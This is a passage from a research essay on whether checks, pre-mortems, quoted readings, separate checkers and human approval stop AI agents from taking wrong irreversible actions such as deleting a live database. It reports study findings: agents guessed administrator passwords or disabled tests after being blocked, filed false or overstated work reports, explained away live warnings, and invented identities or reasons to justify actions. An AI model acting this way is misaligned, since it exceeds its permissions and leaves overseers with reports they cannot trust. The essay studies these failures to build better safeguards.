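> The deletion has done serious damage, so this was probably not the test database. The settings file changed at 10:40 today, and the note on the change mentions a customer complaint. Before deleting anything, I will query the server's name and its newest order over this connection. If the name is "orders-live" or the newest order is only minutes old, the connection may still lead to the live server, so I will stop and ask the user.

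The empty version names the failure that is about to happen, but it would fit any other deletion just as well. The only check it proposes would pass, because there is a backup from midnight. The agent would confirm the backup and delete the customers' orders.

The two versions differ mainly because of the recent change to the settings file, which the agent could find with a read-only command. Knowing about that change turns "the wrong database" into a particular mistake with a particular cause, from which the agent can predict what the server will return. Other alarming evidence could serve the same purpose, such as a list of connected programs that includes the customer website or a record of an earlier incident in which someone forgot to change the settings back.

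If the harness always queried the server for its name, it could catch this error without the agent having to imagine a failure. But the name would not show that the sales demonstration needed the test database. A login record showing that a sales account had used the database that morning would be useful evidence, and asking who the deletion might have harmed could lead the agent to look for it.

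### An experiment that would separate the three effects

A direct test would have agents do routine jobs on copies of realistic systems, under four instructions:

1. Do the task as usual.
2. Before acting, describe what success will look like.
3. Before acting, describe what could go wrong.
4. Before acting, assume that the task did serious damage and explain how.

The researchers would hold the last three instructions to the same length and run each of the four with and without a list of real past failures, making eight groups.

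The tasks would come in pairs that look the same. One task in each pair would be safe, and the other would contain a trap that the agent could discover with a read-only query. The trap could be settings that lead to the live server, a state file that someone has replaced, or a folder that links to live files. Only half of the traps would resemble failures on the list.

The researchers should measure three things from the system's logs, because the agent's own account may be wrong: how often the agent did damage, whether it made the revealing query before acting, and how often it stopped needlessly on the safe tasks. If the plain agent falls into 10% of the traps and a good pre-mortem halves that, the formula from the surgical studies gives about 430 tasks with traps per group. With as many safe tasks, the eight groups would need roughly 6,900 runs, which is feasible because the study doesn't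 require recruiting hospitals. The researchers would need hundreds of different tasks, since repeating a few many times would mostly show how the agent handles those few.

If describing success prevents as much damage as describing failure, the benefit comes from extra reasoning, and developers can leave out the imagined failure. If assuming failure prevents more damage than asking what could go wrong, without causing more needless stops on safe tasks, Klein's one-sentence announcement of failure is worth including. If the list of past failures helps only with similar traps, developers should turn its entries into queries that the harness runs every time.

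## Does a check the agent writes for itself change what it does?

A developer can tell an agent to check its target before deleting anything, and the agent can comply by writing "verified: this is the test database" and then running the command. That line is a real check only if the agent would have written something different about the wrong database and then acted differently. The Delta first officer who replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" when the flaps were not extended would have given the same reply if they had been. A check also fails if a crew reads a warning correctly but carries on anyway.

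Writing a check could help an agent by leading it to make a query first and learn a fact it didn't have, or to use facts already in its prompt.

### Cooking plans in a simulated kitchen

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested the second possibility in *SIMMER*. They had six language models plan 100 cooking tasks from a written description of a kitchen, without observing anything as they planned. A program then carried out each plan and tracked details such as which surfaces raw meat had touched.

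It counted two kinds of failure. An immediate failure blocks the next step, for example when the cook tries to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. A latent failure (Reason's term) lets the plan continue, for example when the cook cuts raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same board. Deleting the wrong database is a latent failure, because the command succeeds.

Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the model received its own draft back with a checklist of common errors and wrote a corrected plan. In the other, it had to predict what each step would change before committing to it, look for hazards, and revise the step if it found any. The table gives the number of plans out of 100 that contained any failure, with the number containing a latent failure in parentheses:

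| What the model did | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a plan | 87 (56) | 83 (32) | 89 (29) |
| Revised it against a checklist | 65 (14) | 73 (29) | 56 (16) |
| Predicted state changes before each step | 46 (17) | 76 (24) | 48 (20) |

For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicting state changes reduced failures much more than the checklist did, but the difference came from immediate failures, which an agent at work would usually notice from an error message. The checklist reduced latent failures about as much. Each remedy left 14 GPT-5.4 plans and 16 Claude Opus 4.6 plans with an irreversible failure.

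Those two models also ran with higher reasoning settings when they predicted state changes. GPT-5.4 went from low to high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 had its thinking mode turned on. Gemini 3 Flash kept its settings and improved only from 83 to 76. Extra reasoning may therefore explain much of the gain, although DeepSeek V3 improved from 99 to 74 with unchanged settings.

The content of the check mattered too. Lu and colleagues split the state-prediction instructions in two and tried each half on GPT-5.4, which made 1.11 latent failures per plan without either half. It made 1.13 when told to track what the cook was holding and which containers were open, and 0.55 when told to look for particular hazards, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables. The researchers knew which hazards their program would look for, but a developer writing a check for a real system doesn't have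 that advantage.

When GPT-5.4 could see the result of each action before choosing the next, its immediate failures nearly disappeared, but its latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan. The feedback showed that the knife had cut the lettuce, just as the database's response shows that the deletion succeeded, but neither shows whether the agent should have taken the action.

### Twelve models in a cockpit

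*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44, and turns their handbooks' emergency procedures into 73 tasks, such as responding to an electrical fire or an engine failure after take-off. A captain flies the aircraft, while the model reads the instruments, sets the switches and decides when the procedure is complete. The model has no handbook or checklist, so it must remember the steps.

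Twelve models attempted each task three times. A run succeeded only if the model finished the whole procedure without breaking any safety limit. Success rates ranged from 12.3% for the weakest model to 72.6% for the best, GPT-5.6-sol. Of the 2,628 runs, 296 (about one in nine) broke a safety limit, for example by opening the cabin vents before the fire was out. Only 20 of those 296 finished the procedure.

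In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical results but left something else undone. Every model had instructions to complete each applicable step and a warning that normal instrument readings don't prove the procedure is finished.

Many of these omissions resemble lapses. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the steps missing from failed runs were ones the model had carried out in another attempt at the same task. The model could evidently carry out the step but didn't always do so, which is the problem a read-do list addresses in people. Yuan and colleagues didn't give any of the models a list, so their results can't show how much one would help.

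Some models checked the warnings and carried on regardless. In one electrical fire, qwen3.7-max read the warning "ELECTRICAL FIRE" and on its next turn declared the procedure complete. In another, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, so the fire kept burning. It then queried the warnings five times and saw the fire warning each time. It reasoned that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents, restored the power and finished. Each reading was current and accurate, but the model explained it away, perhaps because it had not decided beforehand what the panel would show if the fire was still burning.

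The models gave reasons for other errors. To starve an engine fire of oxygen, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers studied closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air through the engine compartment. The procedure in the Piper handbook is to open it. A checklist written by such a model would probably include the same mistake.

Across those four models, the number of failed items with no stated reason fell from 526 for the weakest to 114 for the strongest, while the number with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but if this one holds, better models will make fewer unexplained omissions, and a larger share of their errors will be ones they justify in their reasoning.

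### Does the choice come before the reasons?

A written check can't prevent an action if the model has already settled on it and is writing a justification. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before it wrote any reasoning. The classifier's predictions of the eventual choice scored above 0.9 in all four tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

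At the strongest setting, shifting the models' internal activity towards or away from calling a tool reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. A shift taken from an unrelated decision reversed none.

The written reasoning often adapted to the new choice. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without the shift, the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the shift, it mentioned the same limitation, reasoned that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so. On one test, two AI judges classified the cases in which a push towards using tools had changed Qwen3-4B's choice. They agreed on 58, and in 53 of these they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

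This shows that a model can write fluent reasons for a choice that those reasons didn't produce, but not that models usually do so when nobody is altering their internal activity. A choice that can be predicted early may still change during the reasoning. The classifier's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the choice in some of the remaining cases.

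Another reason for caution is that a classifier may seem to detect a decision when it is detecting the next word the model will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained similar classifiers on models solving puzzles with several possible answers, and read the internal activity just before the model wrote the name of a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the classifier identified the name about to appear 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, little better than chance. In a different model and task, however, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate. This concern also applies less to the tool-call experiment, where the models typically wrote hundreds of words between the point where their activity was read and the call.

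At least one model seems to decide while it reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that has to choose whether to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a classifier could predict its choice almost perfectly in advance (0.997). When it reasoned first, the early prediction scored 0.664, barely better than a classifier that saw just the text of the prompt (0.631). The choice became predictable near the end of the reasoning.

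A developer usually won't know which pattern an agent follows on a given job. This matters less if the check brings in new information. A model inclined to delete the database may write "verified" because of that inclination, but the server will return "orders-live" regardless.

### Rereading an answer and running a test

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models solved maths problems. The models often reached an answer and then re-examined it before finishing. More than 90% of these reviews left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

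Those percentages make self-review look worse than it is, because many of the confirmed answers were already correct. The effect on the final score is a fairer measure. Reviewing took up 17% to 48% of the text the models wrote and raised their accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models could only reread and recalculate, so whatever had misled them the first time was usually still there when they reviewed.

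Agents that work in a shell can test a solution by running it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten such agents on a set of command-line tasks. For each attempt, they recreated the agent's first complete solution and scored it with the official test. They could then compare the result of the agent's own check with the official result.

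The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they caught. At those rates, they would repair about 30 of every 100 wrong solutions. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

Even so, accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, compared with at most 3.5 points in the maths study. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but running a solution may help much more than rereading it.

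More checking can also do harm. *Vestrum* (2026) reports a trial in which a self-check rewrote 82 of 120 answers, fixing 5 and breaking 9.

Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it, as the cockpit fires showed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks and then blocked them, for instance by making the source folder read-only. In tasks that only outside help could unblock, agents collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, usually within a few steps. In a third of the runs, agents still kept trying until they reached the 80-step limit. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the test they were supposed to pass, and all the detected cases came after the agent had the evidence.

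Giving the agents a tool to ask a person for help cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and hardly improved. The tool gave agents an acceptable way to stop. A check before deletion probably needs to do the same, because otherwise an agent that finds the wrong server name may look for some way to finish the job.

### Quoting a reading

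Two checks before the invented deletion might look like this. The first is a recital:

> Verified: this is the test database and a backup exists. Proceeding with the deletion.

The other quotes a fresh reading:

> You asked me to delete orders-test. At 14:32 I queried the server over the connection that the deletion would use. It returned the database name "orders-live", and the newest order there is from 14:30. The names do not match, so I have not deleted anything. Which database did you mean?

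The agent can't write the quoted version honestly without looking, because the time and the newest order appear nowhere else in its prompt. Quoting should therefore push an agent to look, much as pointing drew the eyes of Haga's students.

A model can still invent an order number as easily as a pilot can recite a flap setting without looking. No airline had a record of where its pilots were looking, but the harness records every query and its output. A short program could therefore refuse the deletion unless the quoted text appears in the output of a query the agent made after the last change to the connection.

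Parts of this idea are already in use. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which each claim about an agent's work points to the tool call or output that supports it. Where possible, a program tests the claim against that source and rejects it if the test fails. A prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells a checker to list each requirement with "the probe you RAN + what it showed", and to report "unverified" with a reason if it can't run the decisive test. The prompt also warns against proxies, which are weaker checks that a wrong answer could pass. For example, checking that a backup file exists is a proxy for checking that it can be restored.

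Agents make unsupported claims often enough to justify a check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a much smaller case study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), four of ten fixes that agents had declared complete failed a mechanical recheck.

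Quoting would prevent only some of these claims, though. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69% of them, sometimes after real edits and passing checks. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user got the same errors after a restart. Similarly, an agent could correctly quote "orders-test" and wrongly conclude that nobody needs the data.

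A tool's wording can also make a reading misleading. Suppose the agent asks for the newest order and gets "no results" because its account isn't allowed to read that table. It could quote the output exactly and conclude that the database is empty. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares tool outputs that disclose their limitations with outputs that leave them out. In all but one category of test, agents overclaimed much less when they saw the disclosures. When the disclosures were missing, models checking the agents' answers often accepted the overclaims too.

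The cockpit fires suggest that the agent should also write down the result it expects before it makes the query. An agent that has written "if the fire is out, there will be no warnings" would find it harder to decide afterwards that the warning is left over from earlier. Nuclear workers make this kind of prediction in the "think" step of STAR. It may not be enough, since models can also find reasons to ignore a rule they have just written.

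### A test that would settle it

None of these studies compares an agent that must quote a fresh reading with one that may just write "verified". *Vestrum* comes closest, reporting self-checks that relied on different kinds of evidence. An adversary that ran tests on finished code improved results on two tasks but used 18 to 43 times as much text. A check in which the agent graded its own work against each requirement also improved results on two tasks, but worsened them on others and used about twice as much text. These trials involved different settings and few tasks, so they can't show which kind of evidence is better.

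A proper test could use pairs of safe and dangerous tasks like those proposed for pre-mortems, and randomly assign agents to five versions of the same job:

| Before deleting, the agent must | Compared with the row above, this shows |
|---|---|
| Do nothing extra | – |
| Write "verified" or "not verified" | Whether writing a verdict helps |
| Make a query, then write "verified" or "not verified" | Whether looking helps |
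| Make a query, then quote the result beside the expected value | Whether quoting helps |
| Read a result that the harness has fetched, and write nothing | Whether the agent needs to do the checking itself |

The researchers would count wrong deletions and needless stops from the system's logs. The logs should also record which agents made a query. If the agents that wrote only a verdict often made one anyway, the benefit of requiring a query would look smaller than it is.

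Looking will probably matter more than quoting, so measuring the effect of quoting would take many runs. If agents that looked and wrote "verified" still deleted the wrong database in 4% of dangerous tasks, and quoting halved that rate, the formula from the surgical studies gives about 1,140 dangerous tasks for each version. With as many safe tasks, the five versions would need about 11,400 runs in total.

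A developer can test a single agent more simply on a copy of the system. The test harness lets the agent make its usual check but replaces the server's answer with the wrong name in half of the runs. If the check works, the agent should stop in those runs and carry on in the others. If the agent deletes the database in 20 of 50 runs where it received the wrong name, the check failed to control the action in 40% of them, however careful the written reasoning looks.

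## Does a separate checker catch more, and what does it cost?

If an agent tends to read a warning and carry on, its developer can have the harness hold each risky command until a separate checker approves it. The checker can be the same model in a new conversation, a different model, or an ordinary program with fixed rules.

These checkers are listed from least to most independent of the agent. The same model may well accept the same wrong belief again. A model from another company had different training, though probably on much of the same text. A program can't be persuaded by the agent's argument, but it tests only what its author thought of. The checker's evidence also matters. All three would approve the invented deletion if their only evidence were a folder called "test".

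### The same model in a second role

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had the same model act as both the agent and its checker. They tested two small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The rules required the agent to verify customers' identities and get their explicit consent before irreversible transactions. When the checker rejected an action, the agent received a critique and could try again.

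The airline results, from 150 runs for each row, were:

| Model | Arrangement | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | No checker | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| | Checker | 25.3% | 0.7% |
| | Checker that also has the rules | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | No checker | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| | Checker | 26.0% | 5.3% |
| | Checker that also has the rules | 25.3% | 4.7% |

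The largest improvement, from 0.7% to 5.3%, is a rise from one run to eight. The agents rarely followed all the rules with or without a checker, so adding one did not reduce safe completions by much. The versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

After roughly 85% of the blocks, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. On the shop tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased completions only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain.

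Sah and colleagues also report that the checker stopped 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the shop. That is hard to reconcile with their audit of the logs, where they found made-up identifiers in about 94% of that model's shop runs. The checker probably didn't recognise most of these identifiers as violations. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. A program could test whether the customer or a tool had ever supplied that name. The researchers propose such a test but did not try it.

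The models were small and failed most tasks anyway, so stronger agents may recover better from a refusal. Dantas and colleagues say the finding comes from this one study and needs independent replication.

Afoud and Wu (2026) argue in *VReAct* that a checker running on the agent's own model shares the agent's blind spots. In their pilot, a model with eight billion parameters judged its own plans for answering research questions. It rejected all five, typically because the plan could not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan could do. Each time, the harness gave up on planning and had the agent answer the question directly.

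### Checkers that look for themselves

A checker can also gather evidence the agent never had. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent that reviews the first agent's proposed actions before they are carried out, but only those that would change something. Using the proposed action, the user's request and the history so far, it looks for facts the first agent overlooked and makes read-only queries for missing ones. If it rejects the action, it sends back the conflicting evidence without its own reasoning.

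In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, and an agent that doesn't check the cart will order those too. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks across nine simulated apps such as email and shopping. In 11 runs, the agent never obtained the information it needed, and in 10 it had the information but acted against it.

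On AppWorld's harder tasks, the method raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Part of the gain may come from an added instruction for the first agent to explore before acting. On the ordinary tasks, a version in which the agent reviewed its own proposals did worse than no review (60.1% against 63.7%).

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with less separation between agent and checker. The agent predicts what its action will do, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and tests each one with read-only queries. It goes ahead only if it confirms none of them. This resembles a pre-mortem in which the team has to investigate every reason for failure it lists.

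With Qwen3.5-27B on the harder AppWorld tasks, the plain agent completed 58.4%, an agent with the ACCORD checker completed 63.5%, and the agent that tested its own suspicions completed 84.7%. Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description, and their version may be weaker than the original, for which Jiang and colleagues reported 69.8%. The rebuilt checker did worse than no checker on two of the four models they tried.

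They also varied how the agent questioned itself, with the model's extended reasoning turned off:

| What the agent asks | Writes its questions down before looking | Forms them while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for reasons against the action helped only when the agent committed to its suspicions first, presumably because it could otherwise drop a question once it saw that the answer would be difficult.

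Some of the self-testing agent's advantage over ACCORD came from how the two handle unclear evidence. Jiang and colleagues told their checker to approve by default, and the rebuilt version rejected 8.4% of actions, while the self-testing agent rejected 54.4%. That rate is tolerable when a rejection only makes the agent draft another action, but it would be far too high if each one interrupted a person. The self-testing agent also cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much to run as the plain one, depending on the model.

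### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model as the checker removes the agent's own quirks, but not the errors that models share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

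Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get a pair whose mistakes are unusually similar.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on each question, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

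At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the law questions, so requiring all of them to agree would almost never let a wrong answer through. It would also stop the job whenever the weakest model made a mistake.

These figures count only questions that the models being compared got wrong, so they don't measure dependence between an agent and its checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

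Suppose an agent and its checker each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and on 50 of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one is wrong on 150 questions, so the measure is 50 out of 150, or 33%. The checker would approve 50 of the agent's 100 errors, while an independent checker would approve about 10. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 55, which is close to the checker's 50.

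A confident checker may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 hard science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it very consistently. The sample was small, and at least one of the overlaps was not statistically significant.

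Exam questions test what models learned in training, but training doesn't teach a model the name of the server an agent is connected to. A checker that queries the server should therefore share fewer of the agent's errors than these figures suggest. A checker that reads only the agent's account of the situation could share more, because it also starts from the agent's false premises.

### Programs that refuse

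A checker that is a fixed program shares no training with the agent. In the *VReAct* pilot, Afoud and Wu gave an agent questions that took several searches to answer. Simple programs refused an answer that was empty, or that named a place when the question began with "who", and the agent could not overrule them. The agent without these checks answered the question in none of its ten attempts, while the agent with them answered in eight and declined in the other two.

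The result is less impressive than it sounds because the ten attempts were five questions tried twice. The checked agent's second attempts exactly reproduced its first, so its score is really four out of five. It also had a rule against repeating the same search, which alone may have kept it from going in circles like the plain agent.

In the pilot, the programs rejected 24 outputs and led to eight corrections without any extra model calls. The model acting as judge rejected three outputs and led to one correction, after the agent had submitted a placeholder as its answer. Afoud and Wu found that three lines of code could catch the same error. They suggest using a model as judge during development, then writing programs to catch the errors it repeatedly finds.

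Althoubi's command checker raised false alarms because it didn't recognise some valid options. When it gave no verdict on the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. He recommends blocking a command only when its syntax is broken or the program it names doesn't exist, and merely warning about unfamiliar options.

Refusing in doubtful cases has a bigger downside for file edits. When Althoubi shifted or reformatted files before attempting the edits, his strict method applied 51% of them and a looser method applied 98%. The looser method also put 2.3% of single edits in the wrong place without an error message. The strict method makes sense when nobody will review the result, and the looser one when good tests will catch a misplaced edit.

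### Every step, or only the irreversible ones?

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested how often to check a coding agent. They trained a small model to write a short list of criteria for each proposed action and score the action against it. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model picked one. On 500 repair tasks from real software projects, the results for an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 were:

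| Checker | Steps with alternatives | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| The agent's own model | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Small trained model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The savings are much clearer than the gain, which is about nine tasks in 500 and not much larger than the variation between runs. Zou and colleagues counted the small model as free, although running it costs money.

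Their early trials compared which steps to check. Checking only the steps that finish a job, about 4% of all steps, cost 1.29 times as much as no checking, and the agent solved 76.6% of tasks. Checking every fifth step cost 1.39 times as much as no checking, and the agent solved 75.0%. These were single runs, so the differences in tasks solved could be due to chance. When the agent knew that a checker would choose among its proposals and had to offer varied ones, it solved only about 70%.

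Choosing a better repair step is a different job from preventing a deletion, but the researchers' cost formula works for both. If the checker only approves or refuses, and the job doesn't get shorter, the formula reduces to:

extra cost = share of steps checked × (agent's reading cost + agent's writing cost × b)

Here b is the number of words the checker writes for each word the agent writes. Suppose a 50-step job costs $1.00, with $0.80 for reading the growing history and $0.20 for writing. If b is 2, checking every step adds $1.20.

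Suppose a company runs 1,000 such jobs. Each contains one irreversible action, and in ten jobs that action is wrong. The checker catches 80% of wrong actions and needlessly stops 5% of sound ones. To check only irreversible actions, the company needs a program that recognises them, and the program it uses misses one in ten.

| | Check every step | Check irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 50,000 | 900 |
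| Extra cost | $1,200 | $22 |
| Needless stops | 2,500 | 45 |
| Wrong irreversible actions that get through | 2 | 2.8 |

Checking everything prevents 0.8 more disasters at a cost of nearly $1,200, which could be well worth it if the disaster is a lost customer database. The 2,455 extra stops are harder to justify. Improving the program so that it recognises 98% of irreversible actions would cut the number that get through to about 2.2, with almost no extra checks. Such a program would need to recognise actions like the PocketOS deletion, which the agent sent as a general web request.

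The example understates the cost of selective checking, because irreversible actions often come late, when the history is longest. Each of those checks would cost more than the average, perhaps $0.04 instead of $0.024, but the total would still be less than $40.

Harmless-looking steps can also lead to a disaster, as when Grigorev's agent unpacked an archive that replaced the current state file. A check just before the deletion can still catch this if the checker lists what the command would delete at that moment, but the checker will approve the command if it relies on the agent's earlier reading.

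### When the checker is a person

The user knows things that no other checker does, such as that the sales team needs the test database this afternoon. That is the best reason to ask a person, but it doesn't justify asking about everything. At the rate Waghmare and Sufi found, a user with 20 jobs a day would get about 30 requests a day, or 600 in a working month.

Developers can count how often users approve such requests, but a high rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. If one of the 600 requests is dangerous, a user who reads every one and refuses only that one has an approval rate of 99.8%, compared with 100% for a user who approves them all without reading.

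Planted requests would give a better measure. The harness could occasionally ask the user to approve a deletion whose target plainly doesn't match their instructions, then discard the command whatever they answer. If a user approves eight of ten planted requests, the prompts offer little protection. Measuring how long users take to answer would also help, especially if the time shrinks over the weeks.

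What an approval request shows the user probably matters as much as how often it appears. Grigorev approved the fatal command after reading the agent's argument for it. A request that shows "orders-live, newest order two minutes ago, you asked for orders-test" gives the user a specific reason to refuse. The harness should fetch those facts itself, since an agent that is mistaken about the server would describe it wrongly.

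In hospitals, Westbrook and colleagues linked only voluntary double checks to fewer errors, which also suggests requesting a check only when there is real doubt. An agent could likewise proceed when its query matches the instructions and ask only when the two conflict or when no query can settle the question.

### Measuring what independence is worth

None of these experiments used the same wrong actions to test checkers that differed only in their independence. Oh and colleagues' agent did better than a separate checker, but it also used different questions and rejected far more actions. Zou and colleagues' small model differed from the agent in size, training and how often it intervened.

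A cleaner test would start by recording agents at work on paired safe and dangerous tasks and collecting the commands just before they run. Researchers could then show every command to three checkers:

- the agent itself, continuing its conversation
- a fresh copy of the same model
- a model from another company

Each checker would judge the command twice, in separate sessions, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only the user's request and the command. All would have the same instructions and the same read-only access to the system. A fixed program that compares names would provide a baseline.

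To measure dependence, the researchers would also need each checker's miss rate on similar wrong commands from other agents. If a fresh copy misses 10% of those but 55% of its own model's errors, sharing a model makes the checker much less effective. If it misses about 10% of both, developers don't need to buy a second model.

Suppose checkers miss 55% of wrong commands when they see the agent's reasoning and 40% when they don't. By the formula from the surgical studies, about 170 wrong commands would be enough to detect the difference. If agents fall into one trap in ten, collecting 170 would take about 1,700 dangerous tasks. Every checker could judge the same commands.

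Recorded commands can't show what an agent does after a refusal, which is when Sah and colleagues' agents failed. To measure that, the researchers would have to run the most promising checkers live and count the jobs that end both safely and successfully.
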